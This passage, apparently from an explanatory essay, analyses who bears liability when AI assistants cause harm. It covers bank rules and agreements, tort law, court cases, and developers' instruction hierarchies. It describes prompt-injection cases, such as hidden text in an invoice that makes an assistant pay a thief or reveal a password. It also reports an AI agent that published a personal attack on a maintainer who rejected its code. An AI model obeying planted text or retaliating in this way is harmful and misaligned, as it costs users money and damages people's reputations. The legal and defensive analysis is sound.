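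The user may be able to pass the loss on to the bank. In the United States, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, limits what consumers can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. It applies only to accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, and it excludes most wire transfers. In the inbox example, suppose "what we owe" is a couple's bill for a new kitchen and the assistant pays it by ordinary bank transfer.

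A transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The ordinary version of case D does not meet this definition, because the user gets the upgrade. Nor does case A, because the money goes to the real supplier and pays the user's debt.

As an exception, if a consumer gives someone a card, code or other means of access to the account, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. According to the regulation's official commentary, this applies even if the person exceeds their authority. A father who lends his daughter a debit card to buy $50 of groceries has no claim against the bank if she withdraws $500. But if a robber takes the card from him, or a fraudster tricks him out of it, the withdrawals are unauthorised.

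The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), written after a symposium of banks, technology companies and consumer advocates, applies the exception to AI and warns that consumers "may be liable for mistakes their agents make". The association represents banks, which would benefit from this reading, but it presents the point as a possible gap in consumer protection, not settled law.

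A bank can reach that result in two ways. It can call the assistant a tool, in which case only the consumer initiated the transfer. Or it can point out that the regulation's definition of a person includes companies, and that the consumer gave the login to the company that provides the assistant.

The consumer's best reply is that in case C the thief initiated the transfer. The thief chose the payee, and the assistant paid because the thief's hidden text told it to. The consumer gave access to the assistant's provider, not to the thief. The bank might compare the assistant to a daughter who has the card and falls for a scam, in which case the exception would cover her payment. The consumer might compare it to a daughter whose card is snatched. Hidden text is somewhere between the two, since it works through words, as a scam does, but gives the assistant no reason to think the payment is a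 good idea.

This reply is much weaker in case B. If the user had read the impostor's email and made the payment personally, Regulation E would not treat the payment as unauthorised, because the user would have initiated it. It is hard to see why the user should be better off because the email deceived an assistant instead.

### The $4,800 under both readings

If the payment counts as authorised, the user bears the whole loss. If it doesn't, the amount depends on whether the means of access was lost or stolen. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) sets out the limits that apply after a loss or theft. A consumer who tells the bank within two business days of learning about it can lose at most $50. One who reports it later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the relevant statement, can lose up to $500. There is no limit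 on liability for transfers made after those 60 days that a timely report would have prevented.

If no means of access has been lost or stolen, the consumer owes nothing for unauthorised transfers made before the 60 days end. This rule seems to fit the usual version of case C, because the assistant still has the login and the thief never obtains it. In a variation, the hidden text makes the assistant reveal the password, and the thief logs in and takes the money.

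| What happens | If the payment counts as authorised | If it counts as unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Case B: the assistant believes the impostor | User loses $4,800 | User loses $0 |
| Case C: the assistant obeys hidden text | User loses $4,800 | User loses $0 |
| Variation on C: the thief obtains the password | User loses $4,800 | User loses $50, or up to $500 after a late report |

The figures in the last column assume that the user reports the payment within the 60 days. In the variation, the $500 limit applies to a late report only if money leaves the account after the two business days and the bank can show that a prompt report would have stopped it. If the thief took the $4,800 before the user knew anything was wrong, the user would still lose only $50.

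Repeated payments are riskier for the user. Suppose the hidden text makes the assistant send $4,800 every month, and the first payment appears on a statement sent on 30 January. The 60 days end on 31 March. If the user notices in mid-April, they could bear the full loss of a payment made on 10 April, even on the reading that favours them. In the public record of AI incidents that Vogel cites, the median incident took 70 days to come to light, so a user could realistically notice too late.

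A user's carelessness makes little difference to who bears the loss. Benton explains that a bank can't increase a consumer's liability because of negligence, even if the consumer wrote the PIN on the card. A careless user could therefore recover the full $4,800 if the payment counts as unauthorised, while even a user who took every precaution would recover nothing if it counts as authorised. That is hard to defend as fair, but it spares banks and customers an argument about how careful the customer was.

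Businesses have less protection. Their transfers generally fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of model rules that the states have enacted. If the bank and the business have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the business usually bears the loss even if nobody there authorised the payment. An exception applies when the thief did not get in through the business's own people or systems, but it will rarely help a firm whose assistant had the password.

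A bank can also pay by account number alone. Under Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2024), a payment may be final even if the number doesn't match the named recipient, and the customer bears losses from a wrong number. The impostor in case B relies on such a mismatch.

### The terms banks adopted in November 2026

Several large American banks have tried to settle the question by contract. Citibank added a section on third-party AI agents to its *Citi® Online User Agreement* (2026) in November. The section cautions customers against using these agents at all. If a customer gives one access, the bank will consider "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". Citibank accepts no duty to investigate, even when the agent's actions conflict with the customer's prompts. Under these terms, a payment to a new account would count as authorized even if the customer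 could prove they had told the assistant never to pay new accounts.

The section also covers credentials that are "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed to other persons or AI agents". If criminals hack the assistant's provider and steal the customer's password, Citibank will treat what they do with it as authorised by the customer. The definition of an AI agent includes software that takes "non-autonomous action", so an ordinary budgeting program that logs in to the account might also count.

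Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises terms that took effect on 24 November, under which requests that come through a third-party AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The bank already had a similar rule for human delegates. Under the May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), customers authorise all their delegates' actions, "including those you did not want or intend", and are solely responsible for them unless the law prohibits that.

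Under the general rule on shared logins in Citizens Bank's *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions*, a customer who lets a third party use the service is responsible for that party's payments "even if that third-party exceeds your authorization". PNC and Citizens have joined the banks tightening their terms on AI agents, according to a report on the Korean news site Wikitree, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

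Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking* uses somewhat milder wording. From 14 January 2027, the bank may treat an agent's instructions as authorised, subject to applicable law, until the customer changes their credentials or tells the bank that the agent is no longer authorised. This is close to Regulation E's exception for shared access. Truist will let agents connect only by methods it has approved, and it has not approved any yet.

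Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi is restricting agents to protect customers' accounts and information, and that Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments an AI authorises. Bank of America also wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and worries about customers who can't trace money an agent has moved. These concerns are reasonable, but banks also have a commercial reason to discourage agents, which they have told regulators could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

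### Can a bank's terms make a payment authorised?

Benton explains that a bank can't use an agreement to make consumers liable for more than Regulation E allows. The regulation, not the bank's contract, therefore determines whether a consumer transfer is unauthorised. Citibank's terms, which partly reflect this, make customers responsible for actions that "exceed the authority granted by you except as otherwise permitted under applicable law".

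That exception appears in the sentence about agents' errors and excesses, not in the one about leaked credentials. Consumer protection law applies either way, but Citibank's terms seem most likely to conflict with it in the leak provision. The customer gave the password to the assistant's provider, not to the criminals who stole it. If the criminals' $4,800 transfer is unauthorised, the regulation limits the customer's loss to $50 or $500, and the agreement can't raise that limit.

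The terms have more effect where Regulation E offers no protection, as with business accounts and most wires, or where its exception for shared access already favours the bank. They may also discourage customers from making valid claims, since someone who reads "authorized by You" may not realise that the payment could still be unauthorised under the law.

PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (8 December 2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers. An inquiry does not establish that the terms are unlawful. California could also object to terms that Regulation E permits, because unfairness is a broader question than compliance with the regulation.

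### Card issuers and the British rules

Unlike these banks, American Express offers its cardholders protection for purchases made by AI assistants. This protection would be most useful in case D, if the user paid for the upgrade by card. It would not help in cases B and C if the assistant paid by bank transfer.

Federal law limits cardholders' liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but use by someone with apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the major card networks have voluntarily relieved cardholders of all liability for unauthorised transactions and added rights to reverse charges, and that merchants' fees cover the expense. It also warns that assistants looking for cheaper ways to pay might choose new systems, such as cryptocurrency platforms, that lack these protections.

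The United Kingdom gives victims of fraud more protection. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most customers whom criminals trick into sending a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, and the customer may have to bear the first £100. The rules cover very small businesses and charities as well as consumers. If the user in case B were in the UK and had personally believed the impostor's email, they could expect to recover almost all of the money. An American in the same position would have no claim under Regulation E.

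The British user's claim is less certain when an assistant is involved, because the rules cover customers who were deceived. In case B the impostor deceived the assistant, and the user had no false belief because they hadn't read anything. A bank could refuse the claim on that ground, but the purpose of the rules suggests that it shouldn't, since the user meant to pay one person and a criminal tricked the assistant into paying another.

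Case C is harder because hidden text need not deceive anyone. The user might instead claim that the payment was unauthorised, for which British law provides a separate right to a refund. But Coyle points out that a payment can count as authorised under British law even when the user exercised no meaningful judgment over it. The user could then lose both claims, because the payment counts as authorised and nobody tricked them.

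British banks can also refuse to reimburse customers who were grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear and specific warning about the payment. Many of them check whether the name on an account matches the name the payer entered. If the assistant sees a warning that the names don't match and clicks past it, the bank may say that the customer ignored the warning, and the customer will reply that they never saw it.

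### Why the answers may take a long time

No American court or federal regulator has decided whether giving an assistant a login counts as giving access to another person under Regulation E, or whether a payment caused by hidden text is unauthorised. No court has ruled on the new bank terms either. In January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association reported that federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on payments by AI agents and had shown no intention of doing so soon. It suggested that the industry write its own rules, as the card networks did.

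The courts may not get many chances to decide, either. Wells Fargo requires binding arbitration for most disputes about its online service, and its customers give up the right to bring class actions. Citibank's agreement for online transfers lets either side demand arbitration. Arbitrators usually decide in private, and their decisions bind only the parties.

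## Who answers to other people the action harms?

Bank terms and refund rules cover people who opened an account. Many people an assistant can harm have no contract with its user, its developer or a bank. The unpaid supplier in case B can sue on its invoice, but someone whom an assistant insults, or whose private letter it forwards, usually has to rely on tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongs other than broken contracts.

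### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a programming library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account on the code-sharing site GitHub submitted a request to make a small change that would speed up the library. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes that the change was clearly AI-generated and that Shambaugh closed the request. The AI agent behind the account, called MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

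In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in any new code. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and spent longer writing it up than the change itself would have taken him. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted it from a human either.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents over long periods. According to Yao, its operator reportedly let it find bugs, submit code, respond to activity on GitHub and write a blog, with very little instruction. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The Decoder reports that he apologised and said he had neither asked for the post nor read it before it went up, which would mean that no human read it before it was published.

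Nobody had planted anything for the agent to find. Shambaugh's refusal was an honest message, but it triggered the agent's action, which hurt Shambaugh.

Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh offered two explanations. A human might have told the agent to attack him, or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the behaviour might have come from the "soul" document, a file that describes an OpenClaw agent's personality and that the agent can edit. The default version includes the instructions "have opinions" and "be resourceful before asking". An agent following these might have treated the rejection as an attack on its purpose and responded with an indignant post.

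The operator's liability depends heavily on which explanation is right. If he ordered the attack, he is as responsible as if he had written it himself. If he only gave the agent a blog and stopped watching, a court has to decide whether that was careless. Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference which explanation is right, since either way strangers can now suffer personal attacks on a large scale, and that may be true for the victims.

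Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then covered the affair using quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him. The site had editors he could complain to, and it took the article down and admitted what had happened. But for the first few days, he had no way to find out who was running the agent, MJ Rathbun.

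### The user's own negligence

A victim's most direct claim is that the user was negligent. To win, the victim generally has to show that the user owed them a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates.

Users will often reply that they couldn't have foreseen what the assistant would do. As with moral blame, whether they could have depends on how broadly one describes the outcome. Yao accepts that a broad description helps to show that somebody had a duty to be careful, but points out that it doesn't show how to divide the fault among several possible defendants.

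The operator of MJ Rathbun has a weak argument that he could not have foreseen the harm. Someone who lets an agent submit code to strangers, answer their replies and publish a blog can foresee that it will write about people who reject its code. He could also have easily prevented the harm by reading each post before it was published.

The kind of harm is a bigger obstacle, because negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and property damage, and it often denies strangers compensation for purely financial losses. Damage to reputation falls under defamation, which requires a false statement of fact, but calling someone prejudiced may count as opinion instead.

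In the United States, a private person suing for defamation must usually show that the defendant was at least negligent about whether the statement was true. A public figure must show that the defendant knew it was false or seriously doubted it. An operator who never read the post had no beliefs about it, so a politician defamed by an agent could find it harder to sue that operator than one who read the draft and had doubts.

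The operator loses this advantage once he finds out about the post. If he then leaves it up, he can become liable for continuing to publish it.

### Liability without carelessness

Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong, even if the first did nothing wrong. If a delivery driver runs someone over while working, the victim can usually sue the driver's employer. This helps victims because employers tend to have more money and insurance than drivers.

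Vicarious liability doesn't fit an AI assistant neatly because it requires a wrong committed by someone else, and software can't commit a wrong in law. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have been liable. The victim would then have someone to sue, but a person who used a popular product as its maker advised could have to pay for a fault they couldn't have detected.

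The developer is the other obvious defendant. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement on product liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous. A victim in Shambaugh's position could propose an alternative that holds any post about a named person until a human approves it. They could also point to the default instruction to be resourceful before asking.

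Such a claim would still face difficulties. American courts have not always treated software as a product, and product liability, like negligence, mostly covers injury and property damage. It may also be unclear whose product failed. The Decoder reports that the operator switched between AI models from several providers, and he could have rewritten the agent's instructions himself. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models.

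### Yao's framework

Yao thinks the law already has most of the rules it needs, and that courts mainly lack a way to decide which rule fits which incident. Yao proposes a method based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, which treats plans as commitments that rule out other options. For example, someone who plans to catch a train at 8 p.m. can't rationally also plan to attend a concert across town then.

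Bratman also describes what it takes for people to act together instead of side by side:

- They intend to do the activity together.
- Their individual plans interlock, so that each means to reach the goal partly through what the other does.
- They respond to each other as they go.
- They stay committed to the activity.
- All of this is common knowledge between them.

Yao doesn't claim that AI systems meet these conditions. An assistant that splits up a task and adjusts to feedback only gives the impression of a shared plan, but users trust it as they would a partner. In case D, for instance, the user believes the plan is to pay existing bills, while the assistant has added buying an upgrade. To determine who is responsible, Yao looks for where the two plans began to differ.

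The framework has three types of interaction, one of which comes in two versions. Yao matches each to rules that courts already apply to people:

| Type of interaction | Who plans | Matching legal rules | Who would be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The user controls each step | Product defects and failure to warn | The developer, if the tool was defective |
| Collaboration, with the assistant following the user | The user sets the goal and the assistant chooses the means | Independent contractors | The developer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
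| Collaboration, with the user following the assistant | The assistant recommends and the user acts | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The user if they ignored clear warnings, or the developer if the product hid its uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift | The assistant pursues an aim nobody gave it | "Frolic and detour" | The developer, under strict product liability |

The second kind of collaboration covers lawyers who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Under the rule of "frolic and detour", an employer normally still answers for a driver who makes a short stop for coffee (a detour), but not for one who abandons the deliveries to visit a friend in another city (a frolic). Yao treats an assistant that has drifted as on a frolic, so the user no longer answers for it.

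A court would sort an incident into these types by using the log to answer Yao's four questions. If a chain of steps connects the harmful act to a goal the user set, the act counts as collaboration, even if the user never authorised it. Otherwise, the assistant has drifted. The answers about permissions and confirmation show what went wrong but don't change the type. The court would classify each harmful step separately, because one incident can involve several types.

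### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard of care for developers, with four requirements. An assistant must describe any high-risk action and get the user's approval before taking it. It must show how certain it is and where its information came from whenever someone might rely on its advice. During long tasks, it must check at intervals that it is still pursuing the user's goal. Whoever controls its records must keep them in a form that reveals tampering.

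Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex can already require approval before they run commands or use the network. Yao points out that these checks were designed for technical risks, and asks whether they also appear before an assistant spends large sums or publishes claims about a person. A single permission request during installation does little good for agents that run for weeks.

A user who relaxes the checks by choosing an autonomous mode could bear more of the blame if they understood the risk. But permission to "send replies autonomously" would not be permission to make up damaging claims about somebody, and a product that treated it that way would still be defective.

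This standard would make trials easier, since a court can establish whether a product had an approval step without judging whether a language model behaved reasonably. But a developer could add all four features without making anyone safer. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to approving whatever appears, and that nobody has tested the framework against real court decisions.

### Davos and MJ Rathbun under the framework

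Yao classifies the Davos sponsorship as collaboration, because buying a sponsorship was an unauthorised means of getting Heyneman into the event. The developer may be liable if the product could agree to payments without a spending cap or an approval step. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the assistant general power to make contracts.

The framework divides the attack on Shambaugh into stages. When the operator told the agent to fix bugs and blog about its work, the two were collaborating. When the agent turned a rejected contribution into a personal attack, Yao thinks the interaction moved towards drift. Once the attack was published, the question became why the agent could post something so consequential without approval. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom he knowingly gave the agent and whether he ignored warning signs.

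It's doubtful that the middle stage was drift. By Shambaugh's account, the post was an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, which connects it to the operator's goal of getting contributions into open-source projects. Under Yao's second question, the attack then looks like a terrible means to an authorised goal, which is how Yao describes the Davos sponsorship.

The classification matters because drift ends the user's responsibility for the assistant's conduct. If courts found drift readily, operators who set vague goals and never checked on their agents would benefit most, because their agents would have more chances to stray and the operators would have an excuse each time. A court could prevent this by treating the lack of supervision as itself negligent, which Yao's remarks about the operator seem to allow.

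The framework is also less helpful when an outsider has planted the triggering content. In case C, no chain of steps connects paying bills with sending money to a thief, so the payment would count as drift, and the developer would be strictly liable. But the assistant didn't drift on its own. The three types describe how a user and an assistant plan together, and none covers a third person who is trying to change the plan.

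### Is the user like someone hiring a contractor?

Yao's most ambitious claim is that a user who sets only the goal resembles someone who hires an independent contractor. A homeowner who hires a firm to fix a roof leaves the method to the firm, and generally isn't liable if a roofer carelessly drops a tile on a neighbour's car. Yao argues that someone who asks an assistant to "arrange a speaking slot" likewise chooses neither the people it contacts nor the terms it offers.

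This rule is acceptable to the neighbour because the neighbour can sue the roofing firm, which can buy insurance and include the cost in its price. An assistant can't be sued or buy insurance, so excusing the user leaves the victim with no claim unless somebody else takes the contractor's place. Yao puts the developer in that place, comparing the developer to a business that equipped a contractor with dangerous tools.

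That comparison doesn't fully support the argument. The company that made the roofer's ladder is liable for harm only if the ladder was defective or the company was careless in some other way. A victim who can't sue the user would therefore still have to prove a defect, and product liability may not cover their kind of loss. The contractor rule would protect the user immediately, but the victim could hold the developer liable only by winning a difficult lawsuit.

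It's also unclear whether the assistant would count as a contractor. The usual test in agency law is whether the hirer has the right to control how the work is done, even if they don't exercise that right. A roofing firm can refuse to let a homeowner direct its staff. An assistant is more like an employee, because its user can generally interrupt it or give it detailed instructions at any time, and it works from the user's own accounts.

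Even people who hire real contractors can be liable if they choose an obviously unsuitable one or if the work is especially dangerous. By analogy, an operator who lets an untested agent publish posts about strangers should not escape liability just because he gave it no detailed instructions.

The contractor rule is about torts, so it can't settle the dispute in Davos. The organisers wanted money under a deal, and an independent contractor can bind a client to a deal if the client has given them the authority. Whether Heyneman owed 24,000 francs depends on the rules on authority and contract, even if he had little control over the assistant's methods.

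Yao's instinct about developers still seems right for users of consumer products, who can't inspect or redesign them. But it would be fairer to victims if they could sue the user for carelessness and the developer for poor design, and leave those two to argue over their shares of the liability.

### "The software did it" as a defence

Courts and legislatures have so far mostly rejected the idea that an AI system is responsible for its own actions. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could claim the reduction after travelling. This contradicted another page of the airline's website, and the airline refused to pay.

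Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and rejected it. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

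The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a company whose own chatbot misinformed a customer. A person who uses someone else's product to answer email has much less control over it than Air Canada had over its website. The reasoning applies more easily to the supplier in case D, if the supplier uses an AI sales agent that makes false promises about the upgrade.

According to Yao, California's Assembly Bill 316, which the governor approved in October 2025, likewise stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using its autonomy as a defence in itself. The operator of MJ Rathbun could not answer a claim under Californian law simply by saying the agent had acted on its own.

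The statute removes one excuse without making anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or were less at fault than somebody else. A careful user in case C could therefore argue that a thief caused the loss with a trick the user had no reason to expect.

### Whose access was it?

An assistant's actions can also lead to disputes with the owners of the websites it visits. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if it identified itself to websites, but Perplexity declined to make it do so. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California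 law.

In March 2026, a federal district court ordered Perplexity to stay out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case went on. *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, explains that on the court's view, an agent may break the law by entering accounts on a site that forbids it, even with the user's permission. Customers could let Perplexity use their passwords, but they couldn't consent on Amazon's behalf.

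The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) depended on an earlier question, whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers at all. Comet runs on the user's machine, where the assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions. Amazon argued that the assistant's actions belonged to Perplexity because Perplexity's servers directed it. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in the user's address at checkout, and said the assistant had no intent beyond the user's instructions.

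The court mostly agreed with Perplexity. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the assistant is a tool. On the evidence so far, it was the user who gained access to Amazon, with the assistant's help. Because Perplexity probably hadn't entered Amazon's computers, the court didn't need to decide whose permission Perplexity would have needed.

An earlier decision by the same court supported the opposite result. In 2016 the court held the company Power Ventures liable for continuing to have messages sent through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed to share the promotion. Judge Smith distinguished that case partly because the court had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook's computers.

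On 18 August, Amazon asked all the judges of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, as the legal writer Kit Yona notes. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Perplexity out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the August ruling stands. The lawsuit went back to the district court.

The ruling treats an assistant's action as the user's, but only under two computer-crime laws and only for this product. The judges said they weren't creating a new set of rules for AI agents. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does, and whether a company with more control over an assistant might count as entering a site itself.

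The judges worried that Amazon's argument could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity break in, and thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that. But they said Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users. If the shopper counts as the visitor, the shopper can break the store's rules, and Amazon could respond by closing their account.

### The person who planted the words

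Whoever writes hidden text to steal money is most clearly at fault, and a victim who finds them can sue to get the money back. It is harder to say which computer crime the thief in case C has committed.

Most offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require the defendant to gain access to a computer. As Judge Smith notes, the Supreme Court has read "access" to mean entering the system or a part of it. The thief only sent an invoice to an address that accepts mail from anyone, and a thief who puts hidden text on a web page hasn't sent anything. If sending the assistant step-by-step instructions didn't amount to Perplexity entering Amazon's computers, someone who left text for an assistant to find seems to have a similar defence.

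A prosecutor could reply that the thief took control of the assistant and used it to get into the victim's account. The Ninth Circuit did not rule out that argument, because it declined to say what would follow if a company had more control. The cases also differ because the user in the Ninth Circuit case wanted the assistant to shop on Amazon, while only the thief wants the payment in case C.

Another part of the Act, which doesn't require access, covers people who knowingly transmit a command or other information and so intentionally cause damage to a computer without authorisation. Damage here means harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. Hidden text that made an assistant delete a firm's files would fit this provision well, but text that made it pay $4,800 would fit less well, because the computers would still work and the records might be accurate.

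California's law is broader because it also covers anyone who knowingly and without permission causes a computer "to be accessed". That describes the thief in case C quite well, if a court accepts that the assistant went beyond the user's permission by obeying the hidden text.

Fraud law covers much of the gap. The impostor in case B lied to get money, which is fraud whether a person or a program reads the lie. Case C is harder because an order to send money isn't a false statement. A prosecutor would have to argue that the invoice was deceptive as a whole, since it looked like an ordinary bill and hid its purpose. That argument seems strong, but it would be simpler to have an offence of planting instructions to make someone's assistant act against them.

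The attacker may be impossible to find, in which case the victim can seek compensation only from others who were at fault. Suppose hidden text makes an assistant forward a colleague's medical note to a stranger. A jury values the harm at $20,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the unknown author of the text, 25% to a developer who left out an obvious safeguard, and 15% to a user who had ignored warnings.

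American states differ on how much the colleague can collect from each defendant. Where defendants are jointly liable for the whole amount, the colleague can collect all $20,000 from the developer, which can then try to recover $3,000 from the user and $12,000 from a thief nobody can find. Where each defendant pays only their own share, the colleague gets $5,000 from the developer and $3,000 from the user, and loses the other $12,000.

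## Whose words may an assistant act on?

Fewer of these losses would reach a court if assistants refused to take orders from the documents they read, and most developers now train them to refuse. Under the developers' rule, an assistant should take instructions from the user and treat the text of an email, an invoice or a web page only as information, which it may use to work out how to do what the user asked. In case C, an assistant that follows this rule notices the order hidden in the invoice and doesn't carry it out. The hidden order is also a good reason to distrust the invoice.

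### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI sets out its version of the rule in the Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, summarised the ranking in the 2024 version as platform, then developer, then user, then tool. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has more levels, and puts the output of tools, such as a web page the assistant has opened, below all of them. Applied to the inbox, the ranking looks like this:

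| Level of authority | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | Treat text in attachments as information |
| System | Other rules and messages from OpenAI | Obey the law when making payments |
| Developer | The business that built the product | "Never pay more than $10,000 at once" |
| User | The person giving the task | "Clear my inbox and pay what we owe" |
| Guideline | Defaults that context can override | The usual tone of a reply |
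| None | Quoted text, attachments, web pages, tool results | Hidden text in an invoice |

When two instructions conflict, the higher-level one overrides the other, or the later one does if both are at the same level. Text at the lowest level has authority only if someone at a higher level gives it some. In OpenAI's example, a spam filter reads a comment that advertises a cryptocurrency and tells any language model reading it that the comment is definitely not spam. The filter should still classify it as spam.

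OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking essentially unchanged. OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as a separate risk, and it added a note that models should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. It also moved its rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so users can explicitly override it.

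The developer's words rank above the user's, and the user may never see those either. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about a developer's messages and that users and developers may want different things. If a shop tells its assistant not to bring up competitors, the assistant should steer a customer back to the shop's own products. The ranking therefore protects users from strangers who write to their assistant, but much less from the business that built it.

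### Claude's constitution

Anthropic calls the equivalent document for its model Claude a constitution. As The Decoder reports, it names Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users as the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh. Claude should treat instructions from any other source, including documents and search results, as information. In the constitution's example, a user shares an email that contains instructions. Claude shouldn't follow them directly, but it should take into account that the email contains them when deciding how to do what the user wants.

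The two companies agree about case C, and differ more in how they expect a model to reach the answer. OpenAI ranks sources and tells the model to treat text in quotation marks or attachments as untrusted by default. Anthropic leaves Claude more room to judge how far to trust a source. Mowshowitz describes this as a contrast between rules of action and an emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision may have widened it.

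A ranking makes it easier to tell when an assistant broke the rule, and so to decide afterwards whether the product was at fault. Judgment may work better in situations nobody anticipated. In practice the two approaches differ in degree, because OpenAI also asks for "context, common sense, and careful judgment" when a tool returns instructions the user may have wanted the assistant to follow.

### How developers train the rule

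Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), a team at OpenAI, introduced the method in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They generated training examples in which instructions from different levels either fit together or conflicted. The model learned to follow all the instructions when they fit together, and to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction when they conflicted. For web pages and other tool results, the researchers simplified the method by treating every instruction as one to ignore.

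In an invented example, a user asks the assistant to pay the open invoices in their inbox, and one invoice contains an order to send the money elsewhere. Training rewards the model for paying the account on file and penalises it for following the order in the invoice. After thousands of such examples, the model should also resist orders it has never seen. The 2024 model did become more robust, even against kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of its training, but it also refused some harmless requests.

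Developers report on prompt injection separately from jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, has a section on each. The distinction also helps with attribution, since a successful jailbreak is plainly the user's doing, unlike a successful prompt injection, which is somebody else's.

Training makes an assistant less likely to obey outsiders but doesn't rule it out, and the size of the reduction depends on how hard the attacker tries. In He and Zharmagambetov's contest, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the most robust model. At that rate, someone who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better by learning from each failure. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had and whether they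 could see the results and adapt.

### Instructions that belong in the document

An honest invoice contains instructions, such as to pay $4,800 by Friday into a particular account and quote a particular reference number. An assistant that ignored them would be useless for paying bills. The instructions don't bind the assistant, but the user has asked it to pay what they owe, and it does that by following them.

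OpenAI recognises that users often give a document authority without saying so. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects the assistant to follow the project's instruction files. The 2025 Spec tells the model to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and to follow those the user clearly intended if the risk is low. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and point out the assumption in its answer. It should also consider how much the user probably knows about the source, so an instruction file in the project folder deserves more trust than a stray file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

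Case B contains no instruction. "Our bank details have changed" is a statement of fact, and the rule allows the assistant to use facts. An assistant could follow the ranking perfectly and still pay the impostor, because ranking whose orders count doesn't help it judge which statements are true.

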